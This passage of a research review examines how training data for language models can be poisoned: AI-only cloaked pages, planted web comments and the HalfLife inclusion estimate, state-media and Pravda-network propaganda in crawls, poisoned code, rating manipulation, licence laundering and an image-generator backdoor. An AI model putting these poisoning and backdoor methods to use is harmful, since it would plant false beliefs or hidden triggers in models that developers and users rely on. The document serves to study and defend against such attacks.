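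The effect of opt-outs on poisoning depends mostly on which sites opt out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%. Using ratings from the same organisation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low factual reporting.

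Skipping sites that disallow AI crawlers could raise the share of misinformation sites in a pool of news sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. If a developer skipped every site that disallowed any AI crawler, it would lose 1,908 reputable sites and 45 misinformation sites. That would leave 1,391 reputable sites and 627 misinformation sites, raising the misinformation share to 31%. This is an extreme case, because a developer would normally skip only the sites that disallow its own crawler. The calculation also counts sites rather than words.

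A misinformation site is not necessarily trying to poison a model, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker. If *p* is the number of poisoned pages on a subject, *h* the number of honest ones and *q* the fraction of honest pages that opt out, then:

attacker's share = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *q*) × *h*)

Suppose 200 accurate pages compare the areas of US states and an attacker publishes 10 false ones. The attacker's pages make up 4.8% of the total. If 60% of the accurate pages opt out of training, 80 remain, and the attacker's share rises to 11.1% without any further work by the attacker.

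The rise in the poisoned share matters for manipulated beliefs if a false claim has to compete with true ones, as seems likely. It matters much less for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, which depended on the number of poisoned documents. The attacker in this example still has 10 pages. More of them would reach the model only if the developer took a fixed amount of text from the smaller pool, which would make each remaining page more likely to be chosen.

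Some misinformation sites turn AI crawlers away even though they never opted out, perhaps because they use ordinary software against bots. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Under another Anthropic crawler name, reputable sites refused more often than misinformation sites, at 18.0% compared with 10.2%. Some sites may also have refused because the requests did not really come from Anthropic.

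Lawful-access rules are only one reason for the gap. Publishers can block crawlers without relying on copyright law, and many did so to protect their income. The EU rule adds a legal reason for developers to respect the block.

### What has happened to datasets and models

Unlike Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined training data. They used FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl's archives. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release, while the share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

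The timing fits the spread of opt-outs. In September 2022, sites with balanced and partisan audiences were about equally likely to disallow Common Crawl's crawler (2.6% and 3.0%), and the gap opened afterwards. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly do not claim that opt-outs caused the change. The web itself changed between 2020 and 2025, and a partisan audience does not make a site's content false. They also found no fall in educational quality, as the share of FineWeb's tokens that a classifier rated educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

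In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. For one model, they removed every document from sites that disallowed any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. News and science pages became slightly less common, and personal blogs slightly more common. If all the poisoned pages were in the remaining 92%, their share of the dataset would rise by only about 9%, for instance from 1% to 1.09%. Their share of the pages on a subject that news sites dominate would rise far more.

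The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge, averaging 42.5% with the opted-out pages and 42.8% without them. However, the model trained without those pages did worse on questions containing facts that someone had altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such claims. This result is the most direct sign that opt-outs could make a model easier to mislead, but it is weak evidence because they trained one model per dataset and put the false claims in the test questions rather than the training data.

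Opted-out text can also remain in the training data through copies on other sites. When Fan and colleagues looked for 50-word passages that matched articles on the *New York Times* site, the share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after the filtering. Many of the remaining matches were on sites that had republished the articles. A developer who excludes the newspaper's site may therefore train on the same article from a site it knows nothing about, where the text could have been altered. The model keeps most of the information, but the developer has weaker evidence of where it came from.

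A new website with no reputation can be crawled on a huge scale if it lets crawlers in. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a site for a fictitious company, filled it with a practically endless supply of generated pages and blocked nobody. It served a billion requests in five months, about 151 million of them to GPTBot and 63 million to ClaudeBot. Getting pages crawled is a necessary but early step for an attacker, and Silvers could not see what happened to the pages afterwards. Because the site assembled them from lists of ready-made content, a developer's deduplication might well have removed most of them.

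### Pages that only crawlers see

An opt-out addressed to GPTBot works only if the crawler identifies itself as GPTBot. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice therefore run crawlers that identify themselves, and they publish information about those crawlers. This lets a website serve one version of a page to an identified crawler and another to everyone else, which is called cloaking.

Cloaking is technically simple. Every request for a web page includes a User-Agent line that names the visitor's software. The server checks that name against a list and chooses which page to send. *A Whole New World* (2025), which warns of pages that only AI agents can see, describes two other methods. The server can compare the visitor's internet address with published or known ranges, or exploit the fact that some crawlers don't run JavaScript.

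Cloaking helps an attacker hide a poisoned page from later investigation, though an attacker with a website can poison a crawl without it, since nobody reads most crawled pages. A researcher who later suspects the site and opens it in a browser finds an accurate page comparing state areas, while the false version exists only in the developer's stored copy. Hashes don't reveal the switch, because the stored copy is exactly what the server sent to the crawler.

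Chen, Chen and Karray measured how common such cloaking is in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). In October 2026 they fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 names, including those of AI crawlers, and compared each result with what Chrome received. Pages also change as headlines and adverts rotate, so the researchers fetched each page several times as Chrome and counted only differences beyond this normal variation. This method wrongly flagged 0.9% of sites, against 7.2% for a simple comparison, and found 97% of the changes they planted in a test set.

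Most of the difference came from sites refusing the crawlers. Between 25% and 28% of sites refused each of the three imitated training crawlers (GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot), and about 4% sent them altered content. An invented research bot got altered content on 2.9% of sites, so much of the alteration had nothing to do with AI. Only four sites addressed text to AI systems and left it out of the page they served to browsers. Two of them included instructions for coding tools, one introduced its documentation to AI readers, and the fourth, a large news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text.

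Chen and colleagues could not send requests from the AI companies' own internet addresses. A careful attacker would check the address as well as the name and serve the poisoned page only to the real crawler, so the measured rate of cloaking may be too low. The measured rate of refusal is probably too high for genuine crawlers, because many sites distinguish them from impostors. When the researchers asked Anthropic's own page-fetching tool to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, the tool received 77% of them. The main survey also covered popular sites, and an attacker would more likely use an obscure one.

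The news publisher in the survey matches a case that others had investigated that summer. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how TIME magazine and an advertising company, Mobian, began placing adverts in text-only copies of TIME's pages for AI systems. Mobian's co-founder told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT might be worth more than influencing a person, because it could affect everyone who uses ChatGPT. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, reported finding separate versions for people and AI systems.

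In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested TIME's pages under several crawler names. GPTBot and ClaudeBot received the text-only copy, with an advert on about a quarter of the pages, while Googlebot received the same page as a human reader. Each advert came before the article and took up between 41% and 70% of the page. TIME labels the adverts as sponsored, but only at the top, so software that splits the page into pieces can separate the advertiser's claims from the label. Those claims would then look like TIME's own reporting.

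These adverts are labelled as marketing, and nobody has shown that they reached a training set. But they show that a page's owner can change what training crawlers collect without changing what readers see. Tests of what a site sends to crawlers are easy to get wrong. Lane's first attempt suggested that TIME blocked GPTBot, but a second program using the same name received the page with its advert. The site had apparently reacted to technical traits of the first program.

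A website can serve different opt-out files to different visitors. Willison (2024) noted that Reddit's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, but a request through one of Google's tools appeared to return a different file. A developer that wants to prove it had permission therefore needs to save the file its own crawler received, because an outsider who checks later may see a different one.

Crawling under a false name would avoid some cloaking but defeat the purpose of opt-outs. *terms.txt* (2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared one. It also notes that sites can't use robots.txt to verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let honest crawlers prove who they are and avoid needless refusals, though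 attackers could also use the signatures to identify exactly which visitor to deceive.

A better precaution is to compare the version of a page sent to a crawler with the version sent to a browser. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services do this and flag any text that appears only in the crawler's version. A training developer could do the same for a sample of the pages it has permission to collect. It would still have to decide which differences are suspicious, since about one site in 25 sends crawlers something different, mostly for harmless reasons.

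### Published lists of sources

The AI Act's public summary lists the top 10% of domains that a developer scraped. An attacker could use such a list to choose where to post text, or to look for listed domains that are about to expire. Nobody seems to have measured whether attackers do this or whether it would improve their results.

An attacker probably learns little from the lists that isn't already public. Anyone can download the three datasets studied in *Consent in Crisis* and rank their sources, as Longpre and colleagues did to find the 2,000 largest domains in each. News sites, encyclopedias and social media were near the top. The largest sources were also much more likely than the rest to carry content written by users, so an attacker can often contribute to them without owning the site. Wikipedia and large forums are obvious targets even without a list.

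A summary could reveal more about a specialised model, or about one trained in a language with few large websites. For example, it might show that a developer relied heavily on one small medical forum. But the summary describes a model that the developer has already trained, so it helps an attacker only if the developer uses the same source again.

The benefits of outside scrutiny are better documented. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation that found material linked to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories in C4, a dataset that Google and Meta have used. Carlini and colleagues counted the domains for sale in ten image datasets, and the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to illegal images in LAION-5B. Both could do this because the maintainers had published the addresses, and in both cases maintainers changed their datasets in response.

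More detailed disclosure helps both auditors and attackers. FineWeb-Edu records the exact address and crawl date of every document, which allowed Bouchaud and Ramaciotti to check opt-outs page by page. An attacker could use the same record to see which pages a developer had kept and infer what kind of page passes its filters. A list of domains reveals much less, but outsiders can't use it to find a poisoned page on an otherwise respectable site. At the level of detail the EU requires, the known benefits seem to outweigh the risk, which is so far hypothetical.

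### Datasets that keep changing

Common Crawl respects an opt-out when its crawler visits, but site owners can also opt out after their pages have been collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated that over 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu had collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. They sampled only from the million most visited websites, which may partly explain why their figure is much higher than the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed. It is not settled whether the law requires developers to apply a new opt-out to copies they already hold. Some will do so anyway, and privacy requests and court settlements can also force deletions.

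Each deletion complicates the check for tampering. If the maintainer publishes one cryptographic hash for the whole dataset, removing a page changes the hash, just as replacing a page with a poisoned one would. A user who finds a mismatch can't tell which happened.

The maintainer can solve most of this by hashing every document separately and signing a list of removals. Suppose a dataset has a million pages and the maintainer removes 80,000. The user checks that each of the 920,000 remaining pages matches a hash on the original list, and that every missing hash appears on the signed list of removals. An added or altered page would fail the check. The hashes of deleted pages also let the developer recognise a page that comes back, without keeping its text. The check doesn't show whether the removals were justified, so someone could still raise the attacker's share of the dataset by using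 false complaints to get honest pages deleted.

Recrawling the web to update permissions is riskier than deleting from a stored copy, because the developer also collects whatever has changed on the remaining pages and has no verified version to compare them with. The order of processing also matters. If the developer removes a newspaper's article before deduplication instead of after, the software may keep a republished copy that it would otherwise have discarded. No study in this area has measured how often such changes let poisoned text through.

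### What contracts and direct delivery can add

Lawful-access rules push developers away from anonymous pirate libraries and give them a reason to deal with publishers directly. Some publishers are also moving toward direct dealings with developers. Reuters and Time now admit only crawlers they have approved, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, let in OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed others.

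When a publisher sends its articles directly to the developer, an attacker has fewer ways to poison them. Nobody can poison the delivery by buying an expired domain, and the developer doesn't need to trust whatever a server returns to a named crawler. Both sides can keep a hash of each delivery to check later whether a file changed in transit. The publisher can also send corrections to its articles. These advantages come from the method of delivery, and they would not stop an attacker who broke into the publisher's own system, because the poisoned articles would arrive with a valid hash and under a trusted name.

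A contract can include a warranty, a promise that makes the supplier liable if it is false. A publisher might promise that it has the rights to the articles, that they match what it showed readers, and that it will report any break-in. This gives the publisher a financial reason to be careful and gives the developer someone to sue, which it would not have if the text came from the anonymous owner of a cheap domain. But the developer can claim compensation only after someone discovers the problem, and a warranty that covers only copyright would not apply to tampering.

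TIME's adverts show why the contract has to describe the content. TIME is a known publisher with an approved list of crawlers, but it served AI companies pages on which an advertiser had supplied more than half the text. A developer that wants articles without adverts would have to say so in the contract and check what it receives.

Records kept for legal reasons are useful after a poisoning attack. If a developer has stored the address, date and supplier of each document, it can find everything from a source it no longer trusts and remove it before training the next model. A short file saying that the company respects robots.txt would not help. The rules mostly let developers decide how much detail to record, so the benefit depends on how thorough the records are.

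No study seems to have compared licensed feeds with ordinary crawled pages for poisoned or altered text, or tested whether warranties prevent it. The closest evidence, from Fan and colleagues, concerns how useful the text is rather than whether it has been tampered with. When they added medical pages whose publishers had opted out to a model's continued training, it did noticeably better on medical knowledge. When they trained a separate model without text from 1,158 news publishers, its general scores barely changed.

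Those news publishers supplied only about 4% of the tokens in the filtered dataset, so newspaper licences could probably replace only a small part of a crawl. Bruegel argues that developers can realistically negotiate with only a few large publishers, since reaching millions of smaller rights holders would cost too much. Smaller developers may not be able to afford even those deals, and would then train on the rest of the web without the newspapers' pages. Developers who do pay would still get most of their training data from sites that anyone can set up, even if the licensed feed were perfectly clean, and a 250-document backdoor would need only a tiny part of that data.

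## How can poisoned data enter through platform uploads and licence labels?

An attacker can try to plant text in a training set without owning a website, because millions of sites let strangers post comments, code, videos or whole datasets. Terms of service usually give a platform the right to use these uploads, but they don't establish who made them or why. Research from 2026 suggests that planted comments can reach a training set, although only about one attempt in 750 would succeed. Labels that mark an upload as free to reuse offer little protection, because the uploader usually chooses the label.

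Suppose someone joins a travel forum and writes that California is larger than Texas. The forum has the user's email address and a record that they accepted its terms. If it sells its archive to a developer, it can truthfully promise that it has the right to license the post, but it can't tell whether the user made an honest mistake or has posted the same claim a thousand times under other names. A developer who crawls the forum instead knows even less, because the crawl records only the page's address and the date. The claim then appears to come from the forum and benefits from whatever reputation the forum has.

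### Comments on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. Their attacker uses software to post comments across the web and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

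P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if an attacker can add text to it. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them.

A comment counts as captured if it remains after software turns the page into plain text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took stored copies of pages and replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

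The last probability is the chance that a page passes the filters, and the researchers used the filters built for Olmo 3. The rules on length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the test for English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed the quality classifier. Together, the filters let through 5.5% of the pages. The full estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

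At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. That many documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Most of the pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,500 of them. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The filters score the whole page, so a short comment benefits from the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages. For example, commenting only on English pages should avoid most of the losses at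 the language filter.

Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% figure includes all pages with comments, and many of those require an account to post. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. If that proportion is typical, an attacker without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, so they did not measure how many comments the spam filters and moderators of real sites would remove. The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits a page after the attacker has commented on it.

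The researchers point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. But an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach that level, which means about 73 million pages in an archive the size of Common Crawl's from August 2026.

Online adverts turned out not to be a workable route for poisoned data. Advertisers can also put text on pages they don't own, so Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. None contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose text is not part of the page, and the little text the researchers could extract came from Google's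 automatic suggestions or stray code. These results cover only adverts that outside networks place automatically. TIME's adverts for AI systems can reach the crawler because TIME writes them into the page itself.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes on web text mixed with planted comments that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which competitor they praised, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence praising the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows the results when planted comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

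| Parameters | Clean, before fine-tuning | Poisoned, before fine-tuning | Clean, after fine-tuning | Poisoned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted every model by about 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed more of the shift in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest and about 14% in the largest. The poisoned comments were written as exchanges between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers wrote the comments as ordinary prose, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

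This conflicts with earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in which manipulated beliefs survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different training data and fine-tuning sets, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The newer experiment still suggests that getting comments into a chatbot's training data is easier than using them to plant a preference in the finished chatbot.

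An attacker would also need many more comments than the 250-document figure implies. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.001%, meant about 520,000 tokens of poison. A comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, so the attacker would need about 10,000 surviving comments and would have to try nearly 8 million pages to plant them. At the 0.001% poisoning rate, the largest model's score was only 2.3 points above the clean model's after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues' documents were also more than 30 times as long as a 37.5-word comment. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of ordinary length could plant even the gibberish backdoor.

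Some developers have another model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This works well against backdoors that depend on odd strings, but it leaves most planted claims in place. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph. Gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of the documents. In the poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% and the harmful content in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

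### State media in training data

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from state media, which governments have published in huge quantities for years, mostly to influence people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media into CulturaX, a public training dataset made largely from Common Crawl. They searched CulturaX for documents that shared long passages with any of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts or 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official ideology.

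They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who checked only the domain would miss most of them.

Counting by domain gives a much lower figure. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the addresses of known state outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and found that these outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The datasets and definitions differ, but 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. A blocklist of state outlets might therefore remove only about an eighth of the state's text.

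To measure the effect on a model, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text, and pretrained it further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles and ordinary fine-tuning in English, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web pages had a similar but smaller effect. A normal training run would mix the scripted articles with far more text from other sources, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect than in the experiment.

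The researchers also found signs that commercial models had trained on this material. Given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it between 3% and almost 10% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test and found that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

State media makes up a large part of the available text in some smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues found that it supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In each language, about 60% of these pages came from outlets under state control, and the totals also include independent public broadcasters.

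State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. But state-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%, climbing steeply after late 2024. The researchers attribute that climb to opt-outs, because pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. This is further evidence that opt-outs can raise the share of unreliable sources, at least among state media.

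### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues think China's influence on models has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers.

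Documents also provide evidence that Russian organisations have such plans. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The documents describe networks of Wikipedia-like sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A project aimed at Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three sites went online, but their hosting company later blocked them.

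Pravda's pages have reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 37 articles from the English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a list of its pages. Still, 40,000 pages is a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion every month, and a developer's filters may remove many of them.

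DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model not yet trained to chat, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The test couldn't show whether models learn from Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after Meta had collected its data in 2023.

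A site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, but the model could not reproduce any of the articles that DFRLab tried. The crawler saved empty pages instead of articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, because their sites load the text with JavaScript. Some of the firms' press releases did not depend on JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one almost verbatim.

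DFRLab concludes that language models' training data is already compromised, and cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern. But that result was for a backdoor that made models output gibberish, and it didn't cover what models say about the news. A model that can recite an RT article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims as fact when asked about the laboratories. The tests show that propaganda can enter training data and leave a trace, but they don't measure how it changes a chatbot's answers.

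At least one developer has tried to filter such material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes removing Russian state propaganda and applying extra filters to Russian-language pages on certain topics. The model's developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war and gay rights, so an ordinary crawl would make the state's position look like the general opinion. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

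### Training data or live search?

Many reports about propaganda in chatbots concern what a chatbot finds when it searches the web to answer a question. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller stresses that poisoning these searches works immediately and does not change the model. A site can affect answers this way on the day it publishes an article, even if no developer ever trains on that article. The site can lose its influence just as quickly if the chatbot stops using it.

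NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenged this finding with a test of four chatbots the following month. Only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because few reliable sites had covered those subjects, a gap known as a data void.

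More recent tests fit that explanation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked popular chatbots 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and they did surprisingly well. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%.

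GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The number of answers that used those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim did not fall. It was 10 without the list and 13 with it, though the sample is too small to show a real difference. Excluding a site removes that copy of a claim, but the chatbot may find the claim elsewhere.

### Code, hosted datasets and user ratings

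Poisoned code can pass filters almost as often as real code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined code from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately generates faulty text and programs for AI crawlers. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters used for StarCoder2, a programming model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The filters check a file's format and structure but not whether the program does what it should.

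Poison Fountain serves its code from a website, but an attacker could upload similar files to GitHub. The experiment doesn't show how many repositories contain such code or how much it would harm a model. Unlike with prose, developers can run some programs to check whether they work, but this test would miss a hidden security flaw in a program that otherwise works correctly.

An attacker could also take over the account of someone who publishes a trusted dataset or model. On sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, anyone with the account's password or access key can replace its files. People who download the latest version then get the attacker's files under a familiar name, with the original description and licence. If the file is a finished model, the attacker can train a backdoor into it directly and doesn't have to get poisoned data past another developer's filters.

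An attacker who used a stolen password to take over a popular dataset's account could affect many users. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, the most popular of which had more than 10 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. A developer can guard against a later takeover by examining one version, recording its cryptographic hash and refusing any file that doesn't match, but this doesn't help if they first download the data after the takeover.

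Chatbot users can poison a model through their ratings if the company trains on them. Many services ask users whether an answer was good or bad, and an attacker with many accounts could consistently reward answers that recommend one brand. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoned data affected reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The company would have permission to use the ratings and a complete record of which account gave each one, but the record would not show that one person controlled the accounts.

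Attackers have less control through ratings than through documents, because they can usually reward only what the model already says. But fine-tuning sets are small, and tens of poisoned examples were enough in some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The number of false ratings needed to change a commercial chatbot depends on how the company selects and weights ratings, which outsiders generally can't see.

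### Why licence labels are unreliable

Some developers train only on works with permissive licences, which let anyone copy and adapt them. The software that selects these works normally reads a label, such as the licence file in a GitHub repository or the Creative Commons setting on a YouTube video. The uploader fills in that label, so an attacker who wants their work in the training set will choose whatever licence the software accepts. Honest uploaders may leave the label blank or choose a restrictive licence, which keeps their work out of the set.

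Licence labels are often blank. Mahari and colleagues worked with lawyers to trace the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 44 collections. GitHub and Hugging Face listed no licence for over 70% of the datasets. By searching the original papers and project pages, the researchers reduced the share without a licence to 30%.

Many of the labels that did exist were wrong. Of the Hugging Face licence labels analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category of use from the one its creators intended, often a more permissive one. For example, a dataset meant only for academic research might appear to allow commercial use. Many of these errors could come from careless repackaging, since developers often combine datasets that others have already combined.

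Filtering by licence can therefore increase the attacker's share of the data, much as opt-outs can, because the filter always favours people who know which licences it accepts. In the earlier example of 200 accurate pages about US states and 10 false ones, suppose that 70% of the accurate pages have no licence and all the false ones have a permissive licence. Removing the unlicensed pages would raise the attacker's share from 4.8% to 14.3%. Actual proportions will vary by subject, and the audit covered datasets, not individual web pages.

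### How the Common Pile handles licence laundering

Licence laundering means re-uploading a work under a permissive licence that the uploader had no right to grant. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) had to guard against this when they built the Common Pile v0.1, an eight-terabyte dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, so they rejected OpenAlex (a large index of research papers), YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts) and a copy of the Hacker News forum on Kaggle.

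They still used YouTube, but rather than rely on its licence setting alone, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own openly licensed material and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. For web pages, their software searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons markers. A marker may cover only one picture on a page, so the researchers checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything.

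They also distinguished the licence of a collection from the licences of the documents in it. FineWeb, for example, has an open licence as a database, but the people who wrote its pages still own their text. A developer who reads only the collection's label could mistake millions of copyrighted pages for openly licensed ones.

These checks take a lot of work, but Kandpal and colleagues still trained two 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that some laundered material probably remains, because finding all of it is very hard.

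Choosing sources by hand also makes poisoning harder, since an attacker can't get a video into the dataset just by uploading it with the right setting. However, the Common Pile includes discussions from GitHub, where a comment inherits the licence of its project, so anyone who can comment on an openly licensed project can write text that qualifies. The Common Pile also includes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, whose contributors all publish under an open licence. In both cases the licence may be valid even if the contributor is an attacker.

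### Harmless pictures that add up to a protected one

A developer could end up with a model that infringes copyright even if every licence label were accurate. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* with an attack called SilentBadDiffusion. In their scenario, a copyright owner poisons an image generator's training data to create evidence for a lawsuit against its developer.

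The attack splits a protected picture into about five recognisable elements, such as a figure's hat or the building behind it. Other AI models then create new pictures, each showing one element in a different scene, with a caption that describes it. None of the new pictures closely resembles the original, and every caption is accurate. A model that trains on them learns which phrase goes with which element. When someone enters a prompt containing all the phrases, the model may combine the elements into a picture very close to the original.

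The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on mixtures of poisoned and clean pictures and used copy-detection software to compare its output with the original. They counted a picture as infringing if it had a similarity score above 0.5. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the trigger prompt produced an infringing picture 33% of the time for Pokémon images and 48% of the time for images made with Midjourney, another image generator. The closest poisoned pictures had average scores of about 0.44. With other prompts, the poisoned models worked much like clean ones.

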